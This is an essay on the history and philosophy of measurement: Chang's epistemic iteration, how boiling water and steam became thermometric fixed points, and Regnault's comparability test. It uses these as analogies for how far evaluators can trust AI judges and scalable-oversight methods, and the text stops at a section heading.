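# Calibration chains and self-correcting measurement as models for trusting AI evaluators

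## How can an instrument be checked if the only check is another instrument?

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists design measuring instruments, compare them with one another and work out how far to trust their readings. AI evaluation, a much younger activity, has the related job of finding out what AI models can do and how they behave. Evaluators now give a good part of that job to AI judges, which are AI models that score, rank or approve the output or conduct of another model or of themselves. In both fields, nobody can look up the true value, such as the temperature of a bath or the quality of an essay, and compare an instrument's result with it. Any figure for the true value also came from an instrument, even if that instrument was only a human eye.

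### The thermometer circle

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. Evenly spaced marks on the tube represent equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly, by as much between 20 and 30 degrees as between 70 and 80. The obvious test is to plot the mercury's volume against temperature and see whether the points fall on a straight line, but the temperatures for the plot have to come from a thermometer.

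Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, wrote *Inventing Temperature* (2004) after getting stuck on this problem. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an interview from December 2023, Chang describes a second circular problem behind the first. With a good enough theory of heat, physicists could work out how mercury expands without any plot, but they need trustworthy thermometers before they can have a trustworthy theory.

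Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning a law). NYU's lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* set it out in steps. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature, that we cannot observe directly. We infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, here the height of a mercury column. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). To find f by experiment, we would need values of X and Y from the same occasions, but we don't yet have values of X.

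The choice of f makes a practical difference. Suppose thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with the space between divided evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. They agree at 0 and 100 because they were marked to agree there, and the readings alone don't show which is right in between.

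One thermometer can be checked against another. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. It suggests first checking the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not presuppose the law being tested. That is good enough for a single experiment, but thermometry as a whole still needs a way to check the gas thermometer.

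The physicist Ernst Mach gave a more radical reply. He held that "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid, so before that choice there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that this makes the choice look arbitrary and fixed, when scientists chose thermometric fluids on experimental grounds and kept improving their standards. Tal also points out that the same circularity affects other quantities. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, and showing that the method is reliable requires some theory of mass.

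### The AI-judge circle

AI evaluation became circular because the workload outgrew human reviewers. A person can grade a chatbot's short answer, but according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision stops scaling when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as how to use a limited amount of human oversight well in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task needs.

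Most proposals use AI to extend human judgment. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists debate among the common techniques and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also finds it hard to see such techniques helping average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

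AI judging without any such protocol is already routine in research papers, and the evidence that a judge is sound often comes from another model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 240 sentence completions from each tested model for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. To validate the scores, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a model from a different company, score 100 completions under the same instructions, and had Haiku rescore them several times. Repeated scoring can show that a judge is consistent, and a second model can show that the scores are not peculiar to Haiku. But comparing the two models cannot establish whether either one's scores track alignment.

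Other researchers still have a person check the judges, but only on some of the answers. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a DeepSeek model to judge answers and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge 3,000 of them again. The two gave the same verdict on 91.6% of these. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers on which the judges differed, plus 252 of the roughly 2,750 on which they agreed. The second batch is the more valuable one because when both judges make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody will notice unless a person reads that answer.

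In *EigenBench* (2025), models evaluate one another. Two models respond to a scenario, a third judges which response better fits a written set of principles, and the models take turns in these roles. A formula then weights each model's verdicts using only the other models' judgments of that model. The alternative to this circular checking is an endless chain of monitors, which Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. If we neither know the right answers nor want to trust the judges, every judge needs a monitor, and every monitor needs another.

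The errors of AI judges would be less worrying if they were random. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether they are, using a kind of grammar exam for language models. Each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, and a model passes the item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Some of the answer key is wrong, or at least native speakers disagree with it, so the builders of these exams pay people to check it. Tang and Qu had three AI models check it instead, on an English and a Quebec French exam whose builders had published every individual human judgment.

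On the English items, AI checkers that simply picked the better sentence matched the human majority 93.7 to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the same checkers caught only 9 to 20% of the items where people reject the answer key, while a single human judge catches 47%. These last percentages are rough because the English exam has just 19 such items. A checker that nearly always agrees with the answer key will score well on agreement with people whenever most of the key is right.

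The more troubling result is that, among items people did not dispute, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those an AI checker wrongly flagged than on those it accepted. A builder who deletes what the AI flags will therefore tend to delete items that models fail and people pass. Doing so raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change them. Part of the gap would appear with any checker, since models also score 13.7 points lower on items that a single person disputes. But the AI checkers' gap was larger, and a repeat on a Dutch exam, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the deletions would matter little for choosing the best model, but they would make models seem closer to mastering grammar than they are.

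A shared error is one that several instruments or judges have in common, so their agreement cannot reveal it. *Measurement in Science* raises the same worry about physical measurement, where a common bias can keep individual inaccuracies from cancelling out when averaged.

### Readings, measurands and a kitchen scale

Metrology distinguishes an instrument's *reading* from the *measurand*, the quantity someone wants to determine. Suppose a cook puts a bag of flour on a kitchen scale and the display shows 508. That number is the reading, and strictly it describes the state of the scale. The measurand is the mass of the flour. To work it out from the reading, the cook puts a brass weight stamped 500 g on the scale and sees 505, then tries a 1,000 g weight and sees 1,010. The scale reads one percent high, so the flour's mass is about 503 g.

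The brass weights served as the *reference standard*, and working out how the scale's readings relate to them is *calibration*. (AI researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, but the word does not have that sense here.) The cook's answer is still inexact, because the display varies by a gram or so between weighings and the brass weights are not perfect either. A careful cook would write 503 g, give or take 2 g. The 2 g is the *measurement uncertainty*, which describes how widely the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand are spread.

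When an AI judge gives an answer 7 out of 10, the 7 is a reading. The measurand might be helpfulness, honesty, or alignment. Vagueness about what the measurand is creates what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, which the cook hardly has to think about. For example, two people can agree on everything an AI model did and still disagree about how aligned it was.

### Traceability and epistemic iteration

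The cook is right to trust the brass weight more than the scale, because the weight's maker compared it with a better weight, which someone had compared with an even better one. This is *metrological traceability*, in which a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links a result to a stated reference, and each link adds uncertainty. At every step, the reference is better than the instrument it calibrates.

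Traceability does not explain where the first good standard came from, when there was nothing better to compare it with. Chang's answer is *epistemic iteration*, in which people adopt a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then correct it with what they learn. For example, people first trusted heat-indicating devices because they agreed with human sensations of hot and cold, and later trusted the devices over sensation when the two disagreed. On The HPS Podcast, Chang gave another example, the electron microscope. Scientists first accepted its images because they matched those of optical microscopes, then used it at resolutions where no optical microscope could confirm what they saw. So iteration produces a standard better than the one it was first checked against, which is the reverse of what happens in a traceability chain.

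NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the last chapters of Chang's book of the same name, takes an example from Fahrenheit, who wanted to know the temperature two fluids reach when mixed. The vessel's own starting temperature distorts the result. This wouldn't happen if the vessel started at the temperature of the mixture, but that is the unknown. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading, and repeating with fresh fluid.

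Suppose we mix three parts of water at 20 degrees with one part at 60, which would settle at 30 if the vessel exchanged no heat with the water. Suppose also that the vessel has a tenth of the total heat capacity (the heat needed to warm the water and vessel together by one degree). If the vessel starts at 40, halfway between the two water temperatures, the mixture settles at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31. If we repeat the mixing with the vessel starting at 31, the result is 30.1, and starting the next round at 30.1 gives 30.01. In general, each round multiplies the error by w, the vessel's share of the total heat capacity.

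The improvement comes from the fresh water. If w were 1, so that only the vessel counted, each round would return the previous answer. The procedure removes only the vessel's error, so a thermometer that reads two degrees high will still read two degrees high after any number of rounds. Iteration can also fail. Chang's example is alchemy, at least as a search for gold and eternal life, where the starting point produced no progress and people had to find another.

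People who argue about AI judges often mix traceability with iteration. A researcher who tests a judge against human labels treats people as the better standard, as the cook treats the brass weight. The same researcher may then use the judge on work that people cannot assess, or prefer its verdict when it disagrees with people. Either choice relies on the same kind of claim as the electron microscope, and that claim needs more support than a high rate of agreement on easy cases. Tang and Qu's checkers had a high rate of agreement, but on the English items they were worse than one person at spotting a bad answer key.

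A long-running philosophical dispute about justification bears on this question. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs justify themselves and that all others need support from these basic ones, so they will want every chain of calibrations to end in something that needs no check. Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself and that beliefs are justified by supporting one another within a system. They can accept a circle of instruments and theories, as long as it can still reveal and correct errors.

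Tal sides with the coherentists on measurement and argues that the history of standards looks unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point free of assumptions. The history of physics fits this view well, and I think most of its readers would agree. But coherence is easy to achieve, and so is weak evidence, if the parts of the system were all made the same way.

 

### The comparison inside AI research

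AI researchers have compared their own measurement problems to those of thermometry. METR, a group that evaluates what AI models can do, has had a book club on Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. The researcher who ran it wrote that people want to understand properties such as the capability or alignment of AI models, but have no good measures of them and do not know how they would validate a measure if they had one. The makers of the first thermometers were in the same position. The researcher took from the book that one should try several different ways of measuring a quantity and trust those that agree, because agreement suggests a single cause behind them.

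The same researcher thinks capability is harder to measure than temperature. If one model is better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, which is more capable depends on the tasks one cares about, so there may be no single number for capability. It is also unclear whether to measure the neural network alone or together with the software that lets it do useful work. And a capability score means little without a measure of task difficulty, which has no close parallel in measuring temperature.

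*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from a more hopeful hypothesis, that AI systems have stable hidden attributes which a proper theory of measurement could represent. If that is wrong for some attribute, better calibration will not help, because there is no single thing to measure. *Measurement in Science* describes a case of this problem in social science, which Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call "Ballung" concepts. These concepts, such as poverty, have a fuzzy scope that shifts with context, and they lose some of their meaning when reduced to a single figure. Alignment may well be such a concept. *EigenBench* avoids part of the difficulty by giving its judges a written constitution and asking only which response fits it better. This makes the measurand more definite but leaves open whether the constitution is a good one.

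## How boiling water became a fixed point for thermometers

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in *An Account of Several Experiments* that he could not find out what the degrees on anybody's thermometer meant. Each maker copied his scale from a standard in his own workshop, "without any agreement or reference to one another", so a recorded air temperature made sense only to people who owned thermometers of the same make.

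Thermometer makers needed a *fixed point*, a reproducible phenomenon that always happens at the same temperature. NYU's notes on the first chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature* list candidates including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Halley distrusted the freezing of water because he thought nobody could determine its temperature precisely. He proposed starting the scale at the temperature of the air deep underground, which doesn't change with the seasons, and using boiling alcohol for the top.

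To check any of these candidates, someone has to find out whether its temperature stays the same from one occasion to the next. That seems to require a thermometer, but nobody could make a proper thermometer without fixed points. Chang's solution starts with the human hand and then moves to an instrument with no numbers on it.

### From the hand to the numbered scale

The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out in *Iterative Explication* that before people had instruments to measure temperature, they knew that winter is colder than summer, and that water freezes in cold weather and boils away over a flame. They also knew that sensation is unreliable in detail, since a lake feels chilly when a swimmer dives in and mild a few minutes later. But water froze whether or not anyone felt cold, so it was reasonable to think that sensations of warmth tracked something outside the body.

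A *thermoscope* is a glass tube containing liquid that rises as it warms and falls as it cools. It can show which of two baths is warmer but not by how much, so measurement theorists call its scale ordinal. People accepted thermoscopes because the liquid rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder, which was their only reason to connect its movement with heat.

Then they found cases where sensation and the thermoscope disagreed. If a person keeps one hand in cold water and the other in hot water for a while, then puts both into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels warm to the chilled hand and cool to the warmed one. The person can tell without a thermoscope that these sensations contradict each other, because they know both hands are in one bucket. A thermoscope in the bucket gives one reading, so it offers a way of ordering temperatures without that contradiction. On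 The HPS Podcast, Chang says scientists sided with the thermoscope because its readings had better qualities, such as consistency.

Much later, in 1846, the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber argued that the body registers changes from its own "zero point", the temperature of the skin, whereas a thermometer registers the heat of its mercury (Christensen, 2014, *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics*). On this account, the chilled hand and the warmed hand mislead because they start from different zero points.

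Chang calls the rule behind this step the *principle of respect*. People who use an instrument respect sensation as the earlier standard, but they don't treat it as final. The new standard does not follow from the old one by logic or generalisation, and may even contradict it. It only has to show "sufficient agreement", and Chang explains "sufficient" as an intention to keep to the old standard as far as that is plausible. A tube that contradicts one or both hands in the lukewarm bucket still passes this test, though it would fail if its liquid fell beside a fire and rose in snow.

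A thermoscope is enough to test a fixed point. The experimenter marks where the liquid stands, repeats the trial on another day and checks whether the liquid returns to the mark. Each time Halley warmed a flask of alcohol, it began to bubble when the liquid in the neck reached the same mark. He also heated a flask of mercury in a pan of water and found that, once the water had started to boil, even the fiercest boiling had no further visible effect on the mercury. This was good evidence for boiling water as a fixed point, although he didn't propose it as one.

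With two such marks, a maker can divide the space between them into equal, numbered steps. The numbered thermometer keeps the thermoscope's ordering of warmer and colder, and the evidence that the marks are constant. It also shows how much warmer one thing is than another, but only if the liquid expands evenly. With it, people could study boiling water far more closely than Halley had, and they found that the vigour of the boil, the vessel and the air in the water could all affect the water's temperature.

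### Water that would not boil at 100 degrees

*The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer with two boiling points, made in the 1750s by George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III. It is marked "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F. Adams was competent, and the idea of two boiling points came from Isaac Newton.

The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the real boiling temperature of water. According to the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*, one of Chang's supplements to that essay, De Luc reasoned that vapour forms in the thin layer of water touching the hot vessel, and that this layer must be hotter than the rest of the water. He called its boiling "true ebullition". The layer was too thin to fit a thermometer inside, so he dropped small beads of water into hot oil and found that they exploded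 into vapour at about 112°C.

He could hardly believe it, and tried again with more water. He used a flask with a long neck about a centimetre wide, to keep heat from escaping at the surface, and warmed it slowly in an oil bath. The water boiled in rare, very large bubbles, some of which threw water out of the flask. Its temperature varied between 100°C and a little over 103°C before settling at 101.9°C.

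De Luc suspected that dissolved air was making water boil too early. Small air bubbles form in warm water, fill with vapour and rise, which looks like boiling, but he didn't count it as such. To remove the air, he boiled the water, sealed it in a tube while it was hot and shook it. As the water cooled, it left a vacuum that drew out more air. This water boiled steadily only when the oil around it was at 140°C. He couldn't be sure that the water itself was that hot, and putting a thermometer in let air back in. So he sealed a thermometer in with the water and spent four weeks shaking the flask. At ordinary atmospheric pressure, this water reached 112.2°C and then boiled off explosively.

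The figure agreed well with De Luc's beads of water in oil, but he no longer knew what true boiling was. Air helped ordinary water boil, and water without air would not boil normally. Chang counts six kinds of behaviour in De Luc's book, from steady bubbling and the hiss of a kettle to explosion.

Heating a liquid past its normal boiling point is now called superheating, and nineteenth-century experimenters took it much further. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at exactly 100°C in metal. In 1842 François Marcet got water past 105°C in glass treated with hot sulphuric acid. The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* gives the later records: 137°C for Donny's airless water, 178°C for Dufour's drops floating in other liquids, and an estimated 200°C for Krebs in 1869. Chang doubted these reports, so he repeated some of the simpler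 experiments. He found that the boiling temperature differed by 3°C between vessels, and his own airless water reached 108 to 109°C before it exploded.

The thermometers that showed water boiling at the wrong temperature had themselves been made using the boiling point of water as a fixed point. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains why their readings still made sense. The extreme temperatures occurred before the water boiled, and the temperature fell once steady boiling began. De Luc got water to 112°C, but he never recorded more than 103°C while it was boiling. Most of that three-degree excess over 100°C disappeared when people boiled water in the usual way, with the air still in it, in a metal pot or a slightly dirty glass one. Ordinary boiling was therefore steady enough to mark a thermometer by, and that thermometer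 could then be used to measure boiling under unusual conditions.

### Why steam was steadier

In 1776 the Royal Society of London asked seven men, including De Luc and Henry Cavendish, to settle how makers should mark the fixed points. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) found that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. The committee traced much of the difference to two causes. The boiling point rose by about 1.6°F for each one-inch rise in the barometer. If a maker dipped only the lower part of the thermometer into the water, the mercury higher up stayed cooler, which could make the instrument read more than 1.5°F low.

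Other effects were smaller and harder to explain. Each extra inch of water above the bulb raised the reading by about 0.06°F, half of what the added pressure should have produced. Hard boiling sometimes gave a higher reading than gentle boiling and sometimes a lower one. With the same thermometer and water on the same day, the reading could shift by half a degree depending on how the committee ran the trial.

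Cavendish had suggested hanging the bulb in the steam instead. The committee tried this in a covered pot with a small chimney, and most of the variation disappeared. Fast or slow boiling never changed the reading by more than a tenth of a degree, and neither the depth of the water nor the height of the bulb made a noticeable difference. Air still had to be kept out, so a loose tin plate covered the chimney. If the pot's lid was not tight, removing the plate made the reading drop several degrees. The committee recommended marking the boiling point in steam, with the barometer at 29.8 inches.

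The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how Cavendish and De Luc disagreed about why the steam method worked. Cavendish argued that as a bubble rises through overheated water, the water touching it keeps turning into steam. This takes a great deal of heat, so it cools the bubble's surface to the normal boiling point. The steam should therefore come out at that temperature however hot the rest of the water is. De Luc objected that steam and water mix so closely that each ought to affect the other's temperature, and that he had seen steam cool without condensing. He accepted the method because the trials gave steady results, and urged Cavendish to keep testing "without dwelling on causes".

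Marcet's work of 1842 supported them. With water at more than 105°C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. By then physicists also had a better explanation, which the University of Cambridge's *19th-century theories of boiling* lays out. If water evaporates into a closed space until no more will evaporate, the vapour is *saturated*, and its pressure depends only on its temperature. At 100°C that pressure equals normal atmospheric pressure. The steam in the committee's pot was very nearly at atmospheric pressure, because the chimney let any excess escape, so if it was saturated it had to be at about 100°C. It makes no difference to this argument whether the water below boils smoothly, bumps or explodes. As Chang notes, boiling turned out to be irrelevant to the boiling point. (Metrologists later moved to the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour exist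 together.)

### Defending a fixed point, with some luck

When a supposed fixed point varies, Chang says, investigators should remove the cause if they can. The committee removed one cause, the cool mercury in the tube, by surrounding nearly the whole column with steam. If investigators can't remove a cause but can measure it, they should correct for it, as the committee did by giving makers a rule for days when the barometer was not at 29.8 inches. Investigators ignore small variations that nobody understands, hoping they will go away.

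Even in steam, the same thermometer gave different readings on different days, usually within a quarter of a degree, though one reading was 0.65°F away from some of the others. The committee wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to," but made its recommendations anyway. This was sensible, because when the committee tried several makers' thermometers in steam, the highest and lowest readings were 3¼°F apart. A method with an unexplained variation of a quarter of a degree was a large improvement.

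Chang sums up all this work by saying that fixed points "must be manufactured". Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, warns against reading this to mean that scientists made the boiling point up. They found an arrangement of vessels, pressure and steam in which nature gives a stable result. But they did choose some of the details. The committee worked out that a pressure of 29.4 inches would best match the average of the existing thermometers. It chose 29.8 instead because makers would more often find the barometer near that height, and because it saw little point in matching the average of instruments that differed so widely. This looks like the principle of respect again, applied to thermometers instead of hands, since the new mark stayed within the range of the old ones without copying their average.

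Luck did much to make boiling water seem a fixed point. Water on earth normally contains dissolved air, which is why most people who boil it never see superheating. The steam point depended on a similar accident, the dust in ordinary air. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken let steam into a glass vessel of ordinary air and got a dense white cloud. When he filtered the air through cotton wool first, he got no fog at all, because the steam had no dust to condense on. Steam can therefore cool below its normal condensing temperature and remain steam, so the steam point is no more fixed in that respect than the boiling point of the liquid. Chang thinks it seemed fixed because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it, although he allows that the water surface in Cavendish's pot may have been enough to prevent this supercooling.

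The steam point also outlasted the theories people invoked to defend it. De Luc described boiling in terms of water saturated with "fire", while later physicists used vapour pressure. Chang suggests that "middle-level regularities" like this one can last longer than the grand theories above them or the raw sensations below them, because people reinterpret both as science changes.

### What stops an iteration from settling on an error?

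The sequence from hand to thermoscope to numbered thermometer to steam point is a case of *epistemic iteration*. In Chang's full definition, people build each stage on the last to better achieve some epistemic goal, such as precision or consistency. A standard can be wrong and still be useful, as long as it is good enough for people to make the next one with it.

But a series of standards, each built on the last, could also settle on a mistake, and Chang does not claim that anything rules this out. On The HPS Podcast, he says that a successful iteration converges, meaning that it becomes stable enough for people to build on, and that they need not pretend it is absolute truth. In Granados Mateo's summary, a standard is justified afterwards, by the success of the corrections it makes possible.

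Elgin thinks people also need a criterion for "better than", because without one they can't tell whether a revision is an improvement. She wants the criterion to be usable in practice, to give the same result when it is reapplied or when different people apply it, and to give results that are plausible given what people already believe. It can be crude at first if people can improve it later. The thermoscope does well by these standards. Two people with hands at different temperatures disagree about the lukewarm bucket, but they can both read the height of the liquid.

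A consistent mistake can pass all of these tests, though. Suppose every thermometer maker in a mountain town marks the boiling point in local steam. Their marks will be repeatable and agree with one another, but they will all be too low because the air pressure is lower there than at sea level. More trials in the same town won't reveal the error. De Luc worked out his rule for the effect of pressure by boiling water at many heights above sea level.

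Most of the errors in this history came to light when somebody changed a condition that everyone else had left alone. Gay-Lussac changed the vessel, De Luc removed the air and Aitken removed the dust. Marcet even found a small error in the standard itself. Physicists had assumed that water boils at its lowest temperature in a metal vessel, but he got it to boil at 99.7°C in glass coated with shellac. In the century or so between the committee's report and Aitken's filter, good results with steam could not have revealed their dependence on dust, because everyone was using dusty air, which is also why the dependence did little harm.

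An error that stays the same under every condition tested can't be detected, and Chang's account offers no way to find it except to keep testing new conditions. (Whether a standard that passes every such test is therefore true is a further dispute.) The principle of respect doesn't help either, because it requires staying close to the earlier standard but doesn't specify how close. This worked for temperature because touch ranks temperatures correctly over a wide range and is wrong mainly in cases like the lukewarm bucket. If sensation had been wrong most of the time, a thermoscope chosen for its agreement with sensation would have been wrong too.

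It is also hard to tell whether an iteration is making progress while it is under way. *Growth From Uncertainty* (Lavelle, 2023) applies Chang's idea to a disputed method in psychology. In a 2007 experiment, Victoria Southgate and colleagues used the direction of two-year-olds' gaze to judge whether the children expected a person to act on a false belief, and found that most did. Of 20 researchers who later answered a call for data on attempts to repeat the experiment, only five had succeeded. When an attempt fails, nobody knows whether the children lack the expectation or gaze is a poor measure of it. Researchers whose theories predict this expectation tend to blame how the method was used, while those with other theories tend to doubt the effect.

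Lavelle defends the failed attempts by arguing that inquiry has to start somewhere, and that a starting point can look bad in hindsight only after someone has tried it. That seems right, but it does not tell the psychologists whether to keep their method. Historians can say that early experimenters were right to trust the thermoscope because they know what came of it, but nobody yet knows what will come of measuring a child's gaze.

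## How Regnault and Kelvin chose between thermometers that disagreed

Once the freezing and steam points were fixed, every maker could mark 0 and 100 at the same temperatures, but thermometers filled with different fluids still disagreed in between. NYU's notes on the second chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature* list mercury, alcohol and air as the three contenders for the true scale.

One response to the disagreement is to deny that there is a true temperature scale. Each fluid could define its own quantity, so mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature would be different things. Or people could agree on one fluid by convention, as Mach thought, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist holds that temperature has definite values whether or not anyone measures them, so at most one of the three fluids can give the right values, and someone has to find out which.

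### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc thought he could find out which thermometer was correct by mixing hot and cold water. If equal amounts of freezing and boiling water are combined in an insulated vessel, the temperature of the mixture should be exactly halfway between the two, and other proportions should give every other point on the scale. The experimenter calculates the temperature of each mixture and checks which thermometer agrees with the calculation.

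De Luc published his results in 1772, on a scale where water boils at 80. In the mixture that should have been at 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids he compared, and he declared that nature had surely given us this mineral for making thermometers.

The calculation assumes that the specific heat of water is constant, meaning that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that a kilogram of water needs 1 unit of heat per degree below 50 and 1.1 units per degree above, on a scale from 0 to 100. A kilogram of boiling water then holds 105 units more than a kilogram of freezing water. After the two are mixed, each kilogram holds 52.5 units more than it would at freezing, so the mixture is at about 52.3 degrees. A thermometer that read 50 in the mixture would pass De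 Luc's test but be about 2.3 degrees too low.

To rule this out, someone would have to measure how much heat it takes to warm water from 20 to 30 degrees and from 70 to 80. That requires a thermometer already known to be accurate at those temperatures.

De Luc's critics disagreed about whether the temperatures he had calculated were too high or too low. Most thought of heat as a fluid, *caloric*, but they had different theories of how matter held it. John Dalton noted in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. On his theory, this reduced the water's capacity for heat, so the mixtures had to be warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory of 1803 implied that they were cooler. Dalton said there was little use in mixing water to find the true middle temperature until someone had established whether its specific heat was constant.

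In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to settle the matter in favour of the air thermometer by theory. He supposed that gas molecules repel one another because of the caloric they contain. If each molecule holds an amount c and the gas has density ρ, the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c². He defined temperature as the density of the caloric passing through the space between molecules, T = K₂ρc². Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = KρT, where K is K₁/K₂. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is then proportional to its temperature, as an air thermometer requires. The algebra is correct, but both equations depend on caloric, a fluid that nobody had observed and that physicists later abandoned.

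There was also some evidence that didn't depend on Laplace's theory. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had both found in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount, which made gases look like a better choice than liquids. But Chang points out that this doesn't show that gases expand evenly, since they could all expand more in one part of the scale than in another.

### Regnault's test of comparability

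Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, needed good temperature measurements because his government had asked him for the physical data behind the steam engine. In work published in 1847, he asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, and set aside the question of which fluid expands evenly. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances, so if a type is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Chang calls this requirement *comparability*. A type that fails it can be rejected without a theory of heat.

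Mercury failed. What a mercury thermometer shows is the expansion of the mercury less the expansion of the glass around it, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault's figures, as NYU's notes give them from Chang, show mercury in four kinds of glass next to an air thermometer (all in °C):

| Air thermometer | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
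| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

The thermometers agree at 100 degrees because their makers marked that point on each one. By 350 degrees, the two mercury thermometers that Regnault tested that far differ by 6.5 degrees. The air readings are included only for reference, since the case against mercury is that mercury thermometers disagree with one another.

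For air, Regnault varied the density. He compared two thermometers whose air, at the freezing point, was at pressures of 762.75 and 583.07 mm of mercury, so the air in the second was about three-quarters as dense. He heated both and calculated the temperature from the rise in pressure. Their readings differed by 0.17 of a degree near 156 degrees and by 0.29 near 340, where the gap was widest. He concluded "with all certainty" that the air thermometer was perfectly comparable. That slightly overstates the agreement, but even the widest gap was less than a twentieth of the gap between the two mercury instruments at 350 degrees.

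A thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide), however, differed from the air thermometer by half a degree near 137 degrees and by almost three degrees near 320. Air thermometers therefore pass the test as a type, but gas thermometers as a whole do not. The result depends on how broadly the type is defined, and a defender of mercury could have defined it more narrowly, as mercury in ordinary glass, and repeated the test. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

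Awkwardly, Regnault's air thermometer included a mercury thermometer. He needed it to correct for the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held so little air that an error in their temperature hardly affected the result, and mercury is fairly accurate at the moderate temperatures in the tubes. Regnault was also testing only whether the final readings agreed, and if the mercury had spoiled them, they would probably have disagreed.

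Regnault's test has an advantage over De Luc's because it needs hardly any additional assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because it always relies on others that could be at fault when the result is wrong. If mercury reads 38.6 in a mixture that should be at 40, the fault may lie with mercury or with the assumption about water. Regnault did still need what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Without it, 360.5 and 354 could both be the temperature of the same bath. Chang says that neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that people cannot accept something that violates it as part of reality.

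But the comparability test can only rule out a thermometer, not confirm that its scale is correct. Suppose someone repainted every air thermometer so that it showed t²/100 wherever it had shown t. The new scale would still read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, but the old 50 would become 25. Any two instruments that agreed before the repainting would agree after it, so comparability gives no reason to prefer either scale.

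Regnault happened to get a clear result, but two types of thermometer could each have passed the test while disagreeing with each other, or every type could have failed. Even with a clear result, as Granados Mateo notes, experimenters can always think of something else to vary, and they have to judge when they have varied enough.

The same limits apply to AI judges. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* had Claude Haiku rescore the same answers, which is like reading one thermometer several times. Regnault's test was stricter because he changed the glass, which should have made no difference. The equivalent for an AI judge would be to reword its instructions without changing their meaning, or to show it the two answers in the opposite order. The judge fails if either change shifts its scores. This test is useful, but a judge that passes it could still be scoring politeness instead of honesty.

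### A temperature that belongs to no substance

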